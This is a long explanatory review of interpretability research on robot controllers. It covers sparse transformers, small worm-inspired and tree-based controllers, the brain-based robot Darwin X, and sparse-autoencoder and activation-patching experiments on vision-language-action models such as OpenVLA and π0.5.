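The circuit for quotation marks had 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects which kind it is, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the text. A different circuit tracks lists inside other lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model failed this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had used their explanation to predict a mistake that nobody had yet observed, which is a much harder test than fitting past behaviour.

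These models took 100–1,000 times more computing to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability. When the researchers kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits became simpler but the model predicted code less well. This supports the claim that making a given model more readable makes it less accurate. The trade-off is not fixed, however, because a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was both more capable and easier to read.

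Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and wrote that such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They also raised the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Follow-up work has made the small models more useful for research. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, which is far less often possible in ordinary models.

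The extra computing would be a bigger problem in a robot than in a chatbot, whose user might wait 10 seconds for an answer. If an ordinary network needs 10 milliseconds to choose a movement, a sparse network that needs 100 times more computing would take one second on the same hardware, and one that needs 1,000 times more would take 10 seconds. Either delay would be too long for a robot that is falling. Nobody has measured the extra computing for robot controllers, and better hardware could reduce the delay.

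Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small connecting networks to translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, the translated change made the ordinary model more likely to use the other type. An engineer could perhaps use this method to study one important behaviour of a robot's existing network, such as stopping for people, without replacing that network. The results are preliminary and cover only simple text tasks.

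### A controller with 19 neurons

A robot may need an unreadable network to process its camera images, but a readable one may be enough to choose its movements. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a lane-keeping system whose control part had 19 neurons and 253 connections. Its neurons and wiring were inspired by small nervous systems such as that of the worm *C. elegans*. *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (Lechner and two colleagues, 2018) had already reported that small worm-inspired controllers could perform as well as deep networks.

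A convolutional network, a standard type of image-processing network, first turns each camera image into 32 numbers, which the control part's 19 neurons turn into a steering command. The researchers trained both parts together on recordings of people driving around Boston and then tested the system in a real car. MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons* quotes Hasani as saying that the team could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision.

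That applies to the control part. The whole system had 75,000 trainable numbers, according to MIT CSAIL. Even if each of the 253 connections used ten of them, the control part would account for less than 4% of the total. Almost all the rest belongs to the image-processing front end. If the car steers left because input 17 is high, we still need to know what in the image made input 17 high. The researchers could map which parts of the image influenced the network most, mainly the roadside and the horizon, but such a map doesn't show what the network does with the information there.

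An engineer can't reuse an explanation of the front end with a different controller. *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (2026) trained the same front-end design with several controllers for lane keeping. Because each front end learned together with its controller, some learned to emphasise the sides of the picture, while others concentrated on the road or the horizon.

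A small controller can still be hard to read. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues measure readability by using decision trees to identify the separate factors behind a compact controller's behaviour and studying how well its neurons keep them apart. A controller with only 19 neurons would still be confusing if one of them responded to both a bend in the road and a change in the light.

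Even a partly readable system can help an investigator. Suppose the car drifts out of its lane on a bend, and a recording shows the 32 numbers and the activity of the 19 neurons. If the numbers indicated a straight road and the neurons responded normally, the front end probably missed the bend. If the numbers indicated a bend but the neurons failed to respond, the fault is in the control part. The investigator can then test the faulty part, although a fault in the front end remains hard to explain.

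Yuan (2020), writing for the technology news site Synced, reports that the small system's errors were comparable with those of larger networks, although the whole system was 63 times smaller than the leading convolutional network. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored best on recorded driving. But Lechner and colleagues found that it failed to drive properly when they disturbed its camera images, whereas the 19-neuron controller was more robust. Choosing a network by its score on the recordings alone would therefore have meant choosing one that drove worse.

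A controller's steering doesn't change the next image in a recording, so tests on recordings can't measure how well it recovers from a steering error. A model that is slightly less accurate on each image may drive better if it corrects its own errors. Accuracy gaps between readable and unreadable models on tabular data and photographs are therefore a poor guide to how well a readable controller would drive.

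### Controllers written as trees, formulas and programs

Decision trees and short programs are easier to understand than a small network, because a person can read the whole controller. The delivery cart's network gives the same output for every input as a tree with two tests. The tree first tests whether an object is nearer than one metre and, if not, whether the floor is darker than 0.2. If either is true, the cart brakes. This tree is much easier to read than the network's weights.

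Decision trees are less suited to smooth movements, because each path through a tree ends in one fixed command. To cover steering angles from −30° to 30° with an error of at most 1°, a tree needs at least 30 different commands. A formula such as "steer two degrees back for every centimetre off course" can cover the same range in one line. Whether a readable model performs worse can therefore depend on whether its form suits the task.

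In 2018 Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama trained decision trees to imitate neural networks by letting each tree act and having the network correct it. One tree played the video game Pong perfectly, but it received the positions of the ball and paddles instead of the screen image. The same year, Verma and colleagues searched for readable programs that could drive a simulated racing car. Their programs could steer more smoothly than the neural controllers and transferred more easily to new tracks. In 2021 Landajuela and colleagues reported that short formulas ranked better on average than seven deep reinforcement learning methods across eight simulated control tasks.

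More recent comparisons have found similar results. In 2025 Kohler and colleagues turned neural controllers into trees, formulas and other programs, and found that the more readable version sometimes performed better. No single form gave the best balance of readability and performance on every task. In Kundu's experiments, control networks written by Claude also beat trained ones, but the networks that lost had only short training runs and might have won with longer ones.

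Near-best sets may well be large for control tasks, because many different paths will take a cart safely down a corridor and feedback can correct small differences between them. If braking anywhere between 0.8 and 1.3 metres from a box avoids a collision without blocking the corridor, the engineer can choose 1 metre. The set will be smaller for a task such as catching a falling glass, where a slightly different movement can fail.

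Readable controllers therefore compete well when sensors or a simulator provide a few meaningful quantities, such as positions, angles and speeds. The evidence comes from standard simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, driving an underpowered car up a hill and landing a spacecraft. A factory cell comes close to these conditions because an engineer can fix the camera in place, control the lighting and put markers on the parts. Lane keeping is an intermediate case, because people can study the small controller but not most of the front end that supplies its inputs.

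Engineers can sometimes avoid an unreadable front end by changing the robot's body. A distance sensor measures how far the cart is from the box without a network that recognises boxes. But no sensor directly measures whether a blanket belongs to the dog, or which of several cups someone means by "the clean one". Nobody appears to have shown a fully readable controller that can handle unfamiliar household objects using camera images and written instructions, which is the kind of work developers now build VLAs to do. A language model can write a readable program for such a task, but the program still has to use a network to find the cup.

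## Experiments on robots modelled on brains

Robots modelled on brains steer by cameras, whiskers and wheel sensors, and many of their networks are far too large to read like a decision tree. Their builders still hope to explain them better than other AI. Chen and colleagues make the fullest case for this, arguing that an experimenter can record every unit in the robot's network, and can also cut any connection and watch how the behaviour changes.

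### What an experimenter can do to a robot

The method comes from neuroethology, the study of how nervous systems produce animals' natural behaviour. A biologist can't restore a region of a rat's brain after destroying it, but an experimenter can restore any part of a robot's network, or rebuild the network with different wiring. Chen and colleagues describe how Gigliotta's group built five versions of a network, each with different limits on its wiring, to control a simulated eye and hand in a search task that people tend to start on the left. Only two versions started left of centre, so the researchers could link the bias to particular connections between two attention systems.

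Robots modelled on brains have these advantages over animals but not over other AI. An engineer can also record every activation in a VLA and overwrite any of them, as in activation patching. Full access therefore can't make a brain-modelled robot easier to explain than an ordinary network. If it is easier, there must be another reason, perhaps its size or the roles its designers gave to its parts.

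### A robot that learned a hidden place

*Characterizing functional hippocampal pathways in a brain-based device* (Krichmar, Nitz and colleagues, 2005) describes Darwin X, a wheeled robot that shows how far this approach can go with a fairly large network. The robot had a simulated hippocampus, the brain region rats need to find their way back to a remembered place.

A standard test for rats uses a tank of milky water with a platform just below the surface. The rat swims around until it finds the platform by chance, and after some practice it swims straight there. The robot Darwin X was tested on a dry version, in an arena of about 4.9 by 4.3 metres with black walls and a black floor. Strips of coloured paper on the walls served as landmarks. The platform was a disc of reflective black paper, 61 centimetres across. The robot's vision could not detect the disc, but an infrared sensor responded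 when the robot was directly above it.

*Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (Edelman, 2007) reports that the network had 90,000 units in 50 areas, with 1.4 million connections. Each unit stood for the average activity of about 100 real neurons. The builders copied the layout of the areas from mammalian anatomy and fixed the strength of the sensory input connections. Learning changed the connections within the hippocampus and from it to the areas for choosing actions. Reaching the platform strengthened recently active connections, and bumping into a wall weakened them.

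To choose a direction, the robot stopped, faced 60° left, straight ahead and 60° right in turn, and measured the average activity of a motor area each time. It picked one of the three at random, with a probability proportional to e^(40 × activity). If the activity was 0.10 for left and 0.05 for each of the others, the robot went left 79% of the time and in each of the other directions 11%. A complete account of the network would explain these probabilities, but if the robot then turned right, the only further reason would be the random number it drew.

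The team trained nine copies of Darwin X. The copies had the same body and brain areas, but different random initial connections and different experiences afterwards. Each had 16 trials of up to 1,000 seconds. The median time to find the platform fell from 532 seconds in the first four trials to 224 in the last four. When the experimenters took the platform away, a trained robot searched mostly where the platform had been.

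Some units in CA1, a part of the hippocampus, came to respond only when the robot was in a particular part of the arena. Rats have similar neurons, known as place cells. The units' responses emerged as the network combined what the robot saw with how it had moved, without anyone assigning places to them.

A robot's body makes an explanation easier to check. According to a patent by Edelman, Krichmar and Nitz (2008), *Mobile brain-based device having a simulated nervous system based on the hippocampus*, two cameras above the arena tracked lights on top of the robot, so the researchers could compare a unit's activity with its measured position. Someone who labels a feature in a language model usually has to judge whether a passage fits the label, which is much less precise.

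Even so, a place label can be incomplete. In *Retrospective and prospective responses arising in a modeled hippocampus during maze navigation*, Fleischer, Gally and colleagues (2007) ran a successor, Darwin XI, through a plus-shaped maze. In roughly half of the cases, a unit's response to a place also depended on the robot's route. Such a unit might respond in a corridor when the robot came from the north but not from the south. The label "this unit represents the corridor" would then be correct on only some journeys.

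### Tracing a decision backwards

Because the computers saved everything, the researchers could work backwards from any unit that influenced the robot's movement:

1. Record the activity of every unit at every step of the simulation, about five times a second. A full trial of 1,000 seconds produces 450 million values.
2. Choose a reference unit that was active at the moment in question, such as a place unit in CA1.
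3. Find the units that connect to it and were active just before it, and note the strength of each connection.
4. Do the same for each of those units, and continue back towards the sensors.

For the delivery cart on its dark mat, this procedure leads from the braking score only to the floor unit, because the distance unit was at zero. In Darwin X, an average unit receives about 16 connections, so there could be around 900,000 routes five steps back, before we discard those that pass through inactive units. Edelman reports a "very large number" of possible paths to the firing of a single unit.

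The paths also changed from one trial to the next. In *Design Principles for Neurorobotics*, Krichmar and Hwu report that the same place unit responded similarly whenever the robot passed the same spot in the same direction, but the activity leading to the response differed greatly. Edelman calls this degeneracy, meaning that different structures can produce the same output.

Each of these traces describes what happened on one visit, and the next visit has a different trace, whereas the rival circuits in language models are alternative explanations of the same event. An engineer who studied Monday's trace in detail would know why the unit fired on Monday but would have learned little about Tuesday. "The robot recognised the place" is much vaguer, but it holds on both days, which makes it the better explanation for predicting what the robot will do.

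Because of degeneracy, removing one sense at a time can mislead experimenters in the same way as patching one unit at a time. Krichmar and Hwu report that Darwin X's behaviour and place responses stayed stable even when the researchers disabled one or more of its senses.

### Which paths mattered

A trace includes every active unit that fed into the response, whether or not it made a difference. To separate the units that made a difference from those that didn't, Seth and Edelman used Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one signal helps to predict another. First we predict unit B's next value from B's own past. Then we add unit A's past and see if the prediction improves. If the average squared error falls from 4 to 2, the strength of A's influence on B is ln(4/2), or about 0.69. If the error stays at 4, the strength is zero.

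Seth and Edelman (2007), in *Distinguishing causal interactions in neural populations*, applied this to Darwin X and used the term "causal core" for the interactions that made a significant difference to a chosen output. The cores were small compared with the full set of interactions and shrank as the robot learned. An earlier analysis by Krichmar, Seth and colleagues, *Spatial navigation and causal analysis in a brain-based device*, compared whole routes through the simulated hippocampus, including a direct route to CA1 and a longer one through two other regions. It led to new predictions about how these routes influence place cells in animals.

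If the cores are right, an explanation of one response would need only a small part of a very large trace, and it would get shorter as the robot became more skilled. But Granger causality measures prediction. Seth, Barrett and Barnett (2015) themselves call it a "statistical, predictive notion of causality" in *Granger Causality Analysis in Neuroscience and Neuroimaging*. For example, if a landmark excites unit A after one step and unit B after two, A's past helps to predict B even though neither affects the other.

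Complete recordings help with this problem because the analysis can include the unit that signals the landmark, which a recording from an animal would probably miss. But a trial of 5,000 steps is too short to test 90,000 units at once, since an equation with more adjustable numbers than observations can fit any data. Seth and Edelman's method therefore also depends on knowing how the units connect.

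Granger causality can also fail when a circuit is robust to disturbances, and this weakness matters more for Darwin X. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses an experiment by Kispersky and colleagues in which the mechanisms that kept a circuit working also prevented the method from recovering the circuit's connections. Darwin X may have the same kind of robustness, since it keeps working when it loses a sense. *A study of problems encountered in Granger causality analysis* (Stokes and Purdon, 2017) raised broader doubts about the method's reliability.

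Experimenters working with a robot don't have to rely on statistics, because they can test the causal core directly. They could cut the core out of a copy of the network, replay the recorded sensor signals into it, and see if the place unit still fires. This would show whether the core was necessary. Keeping the core and cutting the rest of the trace would show whether it was enough.

### Smaller machines

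The walking controller of Beer's simulated insect had only 37 neurons, so it is much easier to analyse. Beer's group had to test more than one speed to find that the slow gaits rely more on signals from the legs than the fast ones do. If the group had removed the leg sensors only during fast walking, the insect would have kept going and the sensors would have seemed unimportant.

Whiskerbot is a wheeled robot with artificial whiskers and a network modelled on a rodent's brain. Chen and colleagues describe a 30-second run in which it first travelled to a target zone by keeping track of its own movements, then started to explore. About 16 seconds in, a whisker touched a pen. The robot turned towards the pen, backed away and went on exploring.

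We can explain each of these changes from three scores, which rated how urgent it was to travel, explore or turn towards a touch. A model of the basal ganglia, a group of brain regions involved in choosing actions, used the scores to release one behaviour and hold back the others. When the whisker met the pen, the score for turning spiked, so the robot turned. As with the 19-neuron driving controller, this explains the choice of action but not the processing that comes before it. We would have to examine that processing if the score spiked when nothing was touching the whisker.

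Barbara Webb's cricket robot was simpler still. Female crickets find a mate by walking towards a male's song, and Webb reproduced this with four neurons that compared when the sound reached each of two sensors. Chen and colleagues note that the distance between the sensors had to match the frequency of the song. If the sensors had been further apart, the robot would have localised the song badly with the same four neurons. As with Walter's tortoises, understanding the network would not be enough to predict this.

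### A chip that neuroscience failed to explain

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether recording, cutting and Granger causality lead to the right explanation of a system that engineers already understand completely. They took a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with 3,510 transistors that ran early home computers and game consoles, and treated it as a brain. Its "behaviours" were three video games: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

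They first removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors changed nothing, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were needed for some games but not for others. The transistors do nothing specific to any game. They are parts of simple circuits, such as those that add two numbers, and the games happen to use these circuits differently. A neuroscientist who found this pattern in a brain might wrongly conclude that some neurons are specific to *Donkey Kong*.

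They also recorded the transistors' activity and found some that responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though these had no direct role in brightness either. Granger causality did a little better. It correctly identified that the chip's registers, which hold numbers temporarily, influence the accumulator, where results build up, but in one game it missed the influence in the other direction.

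Darwin X's makers used all three methods, so this is a serious challenge. A place unit is a unit whose activity matches the robot's position, much as those transistors' activity matched the brightness of a pixel. The match alone doesn't show that the robot uses the unit to navigate. But Darwin X's makers also knew that CA1 fed the motor area and that learning had changed those connections, which is further evidence that the robot does use it. A robot's makers can start from its design in this way, whereas Jonas and Kording deliberately ignored the design of the chip.

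The two systems also react differently to damage. Almost half of the chip's transistors were needed for every game, but Darwin X could lose an entire sense and keep working. Removing single parts therefore makes too many of the chip's components look essential and too few of the robot's, so the results, though accurate, don't show how either system works.

The chip has an excellent explanation, which engineers wrote when they designed it and students can learn in a few weeks, so it is no evidence that some systems cannot be explained. The methods failed because they produced no concepts like "register" or "adder". Even with complete access to a network, we can have the same problem if nobody has the right concepts for what it learned.

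### When the network is only part of the explanation

Beer ran into a different difficulty in 2003, with a simulated agent controlled by 14 neurons. The agent could slide left and right while circles and diamonds fell towards it one at a time. Beer used artificial evolution, which repeatedly keeps and varies the most successful networks, to find a network that made the agent catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. The agent was right about 97% of the time.

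Beer found no neuron that signalled "circle" and no single moment when the agent decided whether to catch or avoid the falling object. The agent moved back and forth beneath the object, and each movement changed what its seven distance sensors picked up, which changed the next movement. To find out when the agent decided, Beer swapped the circle for a diamond partway down. A late swap had less effect than an early one, but the agent settled on catching or avoiding gradually, over many rounds of moving and sensing.

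Beer analysed the neurons, the body and the falling object as one system, using the mathematics of how such systems change over time. The analysis succeeded, so the behaviour could be explained despite the closed loop, but not from the network alone. Although the network has just fourteen neurons, only a specialist could follow the explanation of why the agent avoids diamonds.

In 2008 Izquierdo and Buhrmann evolved one small network that could control two different bodies. It made one body walk and steered the other towards the source of a chemical. The weights were the same in both, so no explanation based on the weights alone could predict which behaviour the network would produce.

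The same is true to a lesser degree of robots with more conventional designs. Krichmar recalls that in Ijspeert's early work on a robotic salamander, swimming or walking emerged from the interaction of its brain and body with water or land. Chen and colleagues describe a later version with a simpler explanation, in which a person could predict the gait from the level of stimulation alone. The robot's spine and legs each have circuits that produce rhythms. At low stimulation, the slow leg rhythm dominates the spine and the robot walks, but at high stimulation the leg circuits stop, waves travel freely down the spine, and the robot swims.

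*Neuromechanical models deepen our understanding of animal motor control* (Ijspeert, 2026) points out that destroying part of an animal's nervous system can show that the part is necessary for a movement, but rarely that it is enough to produce the movement. A robot that contains only the proposed mechanism can show that the mechanism is enough. Ijspeert's group recently did this with the optomotor response, a reflex that zebrafish use to follow the movement of what they see. They built the reflex into a fish-like robot, and it helped the robot hold its position in a real river.

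This is strong evidence about a mechanism, from conditions that are hard to simulate. It is weaker evidence about the animal, which might use another mechanism or several at once.

### Does resemblance to a brain help?

Modelling a robot on a brain gives researchers ideas about what to look for. Krichmar and colleagues knew about place cells in rats, so they knew to compare the activity of Darwin X's units with the robot's position. Someone faced with 90,000 unlabelled units might not have thought of it. Animal experiments also provide an outside check. When a robot's units respond as a rat's neurons do, the pattern is less likely to be an accident of one analysis.

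Naming part of a robot's simulated brain after a real brain area explains very little. The label "CA1" identifies the part of the hippocampus that inspired it, but neuroscientists still disagree about what the hippocampus computes. If they revise their theories, the explanation of the robot's behaviour will change even though the behaviour stays the same. Psychological terms can also mislead by suggesting too much. Chen and colleagues describe a robot whose simulated brain chemistry made it follow walls and stay near its nest, which they compare to the behaviour of an anxious rodent. "It stayed by the wall because it was anxious" is easy to understand, but most people would take "anxious" to mean more than a high value of one variable.

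Many of the designs that are easiest to interpret owe little to biology. One robot from Krichmar's group planned routes with spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as real neurons do. Each neuron stood for a location on a map. A wave of pulses spread across the map, with longer delays over difficult ground, and the robot took the route along which the wave arrived first. The pulse times provide a faithful explanation of why the robot went around the grass, because they show that the pulses took longer to cross it than to go around it. This is easy to follow because each neuron has a place on the map, and an ordinary route-planning program with the same map would be just as clear.

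The distinction between brain-modelled robots and others is also becoming less clear. Ijspeert notes that the best walking controllers are now neural networks trained by deep reinforcement learning. Such a robot may look like a dog, but no part of its network was designed to resemble a dog's brain, so it lacks the named areas that made Darwin X easier to study.

### Does it depend on being small?

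Researchers' ability to explain these networks falls quickly as the networks grow. They could explain the behaviour of Webb's four neurons and Beer's 14 from the sensors to the movement. For Darwin X, they could convincingly describe what some units respond to and trace any one response, but they had no short rule to predict which way a trained robot would turn in a part of the arena it had not visited. Most recent VLAs have between 2,000 and 5,000 times as many weights as Darwin X had connections.

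Tracing does work on larger networks. Researchers now have a connectome, a map of the connections in a nervous system, for the whole brain of an adult fruit fly. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simulation with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The simulation correctly predicted which neurons respond to certain tastes and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. This is a specific and useful success, but the simulated brain had no body, and the neural path from taste to mouth is fairly short.

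Software for these maps finds paths much as Darwin X's makers did. Connectome Interpreter's *Path finding* guide describes starting from a target neuron, moving back one connection at a time, and keeping only connections above a threshold. The threshold makes the result small enough to read, but the explanation then leaves out weak connections, which can together matter more than one strong one.

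Physical tests become impractical sooner than recording does. Training nine copies of Darwin X for 16 trials each could take up to 40 hours of driving. Repeating this with each of the 50 areas disabled in turn could take 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks without a break. Because of degeneracy, the experimenter would also need to disable areas in pairs, and testing all 1,225 pairs would take up to five and a half years. Ijspeert recommends trying a simulation first, since it is faster and cheaper, and building a robot when sand, mud or moving water is too hard to simulate. But an explanation tested only in simulation is most likely to be wrong in those same conditions.

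## Experiments on robots run by large trained networks

Unlike Darwin X, VLAs contain a language model or something close to it, so they are the best place to check whether the limits found in language-model experiments carry over to robots. Since 2025, several groups have tried SAEs, activation patching and related tools on VLAs, and a few have tested the results on physical robot arms.

### How a VLA turns an image into a movement

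OpenVLA uses one network with 7 billion weights to interpret the scene and the instruction and to produce movements. It generates each movement as a sequence of seven tokens, much as a language model generates a sentence. Six tokens specify how the gripper moves and turns, and one specifies whether it opens or closes. The network picks each token from 256 possible values.

π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, divides the work. A vision-language model with about 3 billion weights processes the images and the instruction. A second network of 300 million weights, the action expert, generates the movements and can draw on the vision-language model's activations at every layer. It starts with random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a plan of 50 movements, a technique known as flow matching.

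*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes a looser connection in NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. Every second layer of its 32-layer movement generator uses output from the vision-language model, and only every fourth layer receives the words of the instruction.

In all these designs, the instruction stays the same throughout a rollout while the camera image changes at every step (*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, 2026).

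### Why tools for language models fit badly

Anthropic's researchers could check their Golden Gate Bridge feature by turning it up and reading what Claude wrote. This check is harder with a VLA, because its output might be "four millimetres left, one degree clockwise, gripper open", which doesn't show whether the robot is reaching for a cup or moving away from one.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes two difficulties. Features are harder to name because there is no text to read. They are also harder to test, because an edit that changes one movement may have no effect on the task, or may make it fail fifty steps later. Finding out requires running the whole task, usually many times.

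Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran more than 420,000 rollouts on six models, almost all in simulation. At 15 seconds each, that many rollouts would take one real arm 73 days of continuous operation, not counting the time to put the objects back.

To get around the naming problem, Jin and colleagues scored every feature by how its activity changed around events such as a grasp or a release. They identified these events by finding the turning points in the gripper's path and grouping similar ones from different rollouts. This makes it possible to choose features worth testing without watching a video for each one. The method misses anything that leaves the gripper's path unchanged, such as an object slipping, and Jin and colleagues say that the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

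### Making a robot move lower or slower

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a simpler method that needs no SAE. Each neuron in certain layers of a VLA adds a fixed pattern to the network's activations, and they calculated which words that pattern makes more likely. Many neurons still made related words more likely, such as "slow", "slowly" and "slowest", even though the VLA had learned to output only movements. In a random sample, such groupings of words were about as common as in the vision-language model the VLA came from.

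The researchers then picked out neurons associated with a concept, held them at a high value while the network ran, and measured the resulting movements. In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved about 28% further on average with the "fast" neurons turned up than with the "slow" ones turned up.

They also tried this on a real arm controlled by π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5 that outputs tokens as OpenVLA does. The arm had learned from 75 demonstrations to put a toy penguin in a basket. The demonstrations were split equally between low, medium and high paths, and the instruction did not mention height. Turning up six "low" neurons produced the lowest paths of any condition over ten rollouts, but turning up "high" neurons made little difference. In a similar task with a toy seal, turning up "slow" neurons slowed the arm, but turning up "fast" ones did not speed it up. The researchers suggest that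 the network may already have treated its normal movement as high and fast.

The evidence for the speed result is weaker than for the height result, because the arm carried out the normal command at every step and the team only recorded the command the steered network would have produced. If the arm had actually moved slowly, the network would have received different images from then on, so the experiment did not test steering in a closed loop.

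These experiments show that some neurons with readable labels influence how a robot moves, but not why it chose a particular height for a particular penguin. The labels can also mislead. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of "slow" neurons may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

Jin and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried the method on π0.5, with an arm that had to approach either red or yellow chips. They found six neurons associated with each colour, but over ten rollouts per condition, using them did not consistently move the arm towards the matching chips, and the results overlapped with those for random neurons. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

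### A nearly perfect copy that stopped the robot

If an SAE's rebuilt copy of a network's activations contains everything the robot needs, replacing the originals with it should make no difference. Jin and colleagues tested this on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The table shows some of the layers they tried.

| Network and layer | Variance the copy captured | Success without SAE | Success with copy |
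|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (last) | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 vision-language model, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 (last) | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

At layer 16, the copy captured 99.9% of the variance in OpenVLA's activations, but the robot failed every time. π0.5 performed as well as usual with copies that captured less of the variance, and its success rate stayed above 95% at all eight layers tested.

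Jin and colleagues trace the difference to how the two networks output movements. OpenVLA scores each of the 256 values and picks the one with the highest score. If "two centimetres forward" scores 5.01 and "stay still" scores 5.00, an error of 0.02 in one score can turn a movement into no movement, and the network then uses that wrong value when it chooses the next one. π0.5 outputs the movement itself as a set of numbers, so a small error in its activations usually sends the arm only slightly off course, and the network has a chance to correct this when it receives the next image.

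The closed loop made OpenVLA's errors worse. In failed rollouts, the arm's movements usually shrank to almost nothing. When the arm stopped moving, the network received the same image again and produced the same output, so the robot stayed stuck, as the delivery cart did on its dark mat.

The percentage of variance captured is also a misleading measure, because it gives large signals far more weight than small ones. If one quantity varies 30 times as much as another, it has 900 times the variance. An SAE that reproduced the first and lost the second would still capture 99.9% of the variance, even if the second was the signal for when to close the gripper.

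Grant and colleagues found support for the token explanation. OpenVLA-OFT, which is the same size as OpenVLA but outputs continuous numbers, succeeded 99.2% of the time in one test with an SAE in place. But continuous output does not always prevent a drop in success. Averaged over all its layers, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 95% to 80%, and that of X-VLA, another model with continuous output, fell from 95% to 51%.

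### Two ways to put the copy back

The results also depend on how researchers use the SAE. π0.5 plans 50 movements at once and has separate activations for each. The robot succeeded 81% of the time when Grant and colleagues gave each movement its own SAE copy, but only 3% of the time when they used one averaged copy for all 50, although the SAEs still captured over 95% of the variance. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

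X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 seemed to tolerate averaging, with success rates of 80% and 83%, but this depended on how the researchers wrote the copy back into the network. They could either replace the original activations or keep them and add only the change that an edit makes. In single matched tests with averaged copies, X-VLA succeeded 3% of the time with replacement and 100% with addition. The corresponding rates were 2% and 82% for GR00T, and 0% and 73% for OpenVLA-OFT. Grant and colleagues have no such comparison for π0.5.

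Keeping the original activations is safer for the robot but a weaker test of the SAE. Anything the SAE failed to capture stays in the activations, so the robot can work normally even if the features leave out most of what it needs. An engineer who reads that a robot "kept working" with an SAE in place needs to know which method the researchers used.

### Features that every task needs

Jin and colleagues used the gentler method to switch off single features and see which ones mattered. In OpenVLA's last layer, switching off a feature that changed around events cut success from 68% to 49% on average, while switching off random features made no difference. In π0.5's vision-language model, switching off any feature they chose had almost no effect. In its action expert, most of the top-ranked features each cut success from 96% to almost zero when switched off.

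If disabling a feature stops the robot completely, that explains little about any particular decision, because the robot may need the feature for every task, as a car needs its battery on every road. To check for this, the researchers weakened each of 30 features on the task they had chosen it for and on a different task. In π0.5, the success rate fell by 24 percentage points on the first and 27 on the second. In OpenVLA, where they switched the features off completely, both drops were about 17 points. The features seem to contribute to movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

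Amplifying a feature sometimes gave a more specific result. When the researchers multiplied the activity of one feature in π0.5's action expert by 1.5, the arm lifted a bowl 6 centimetres higher, and the robot still succeeded in all 30 trials. They had picked that feature at random, so finding it did not require their ranking. Amplifying another feature, from a later SAE, raised the bowl by about 1 centimetre. It did not raise the bowl any higher than usual when the instruction had nothing to do with the bowl, so the feature could adjust a movement already under way but not start one.

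SAEs for robots also learn different features when their random starting weights differ, as Paulo and Belrose found in language models. Jin and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same activations with different starting weights, and at most two of the top five features in one matched those in another. The effects of these features were more consistent than the features themselves. In π0.5's action expert, switching off top features from any of the three SAEs cut success by 67 to 89 points.

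### Injecting one task into another

Grant and colleagues start their paper with a failure that many robot builders will recognise. A VLA had learned to put a tin of alphabet soup in a basket on command. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the robot put the soup on the floor.

The network may have learned to put the soup in the basket and misjudged where the basket was, or it may have learned to carry the soup to the place where the basket stood in training. Looking for a "basket" feature won't settle this, because if the basket was always in the same place, a feature for the basket and a feature for the place would be active at the same times.

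The researchers therefore extended activation patching from a single step to a whole rollout. For π0.5 it worked like this:

1. Run task A and save the activations in the last two layers of the action expert at every step.
2. Start task B, in its own scene and usually with its own instruction.
3. At each step, overwrite the activations in those two layers with the ones from the same step of task A.
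4. Check whether the arm moves as it did in task A or as it normally would in task B.

π0.5 followed task A in 99.6% of cases across 1,968 rollouts, and completed task B in only 2.6%. Injecting random numbers of the same size disrupted the robot without sending it towards task A, so the effect depended on what the activations contained.

The other models gave more varied results, which depend heavily on how the researchers treated ties. They scored how similar the direction of the arm's movement was to its direction in each of the two original tasks, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the two scores were within 0.05 of each other, they counted the result as a tie and left it out of the main figures.

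| Model | Followed task A, ties left out | Followed task A, ties included |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

The rule makes no difference for π0.5, which had almost no ties. For X-VLA, 60% of the steps were ties, so the 99.8% covers fewer than half of its steps. GR00T's lower figure comes from a different measure, the velocity of the gripper, and from 180 rollouts instead of 270. Only about 6% of the steps were ties under that measure, so ties cannot explain most of the drop.

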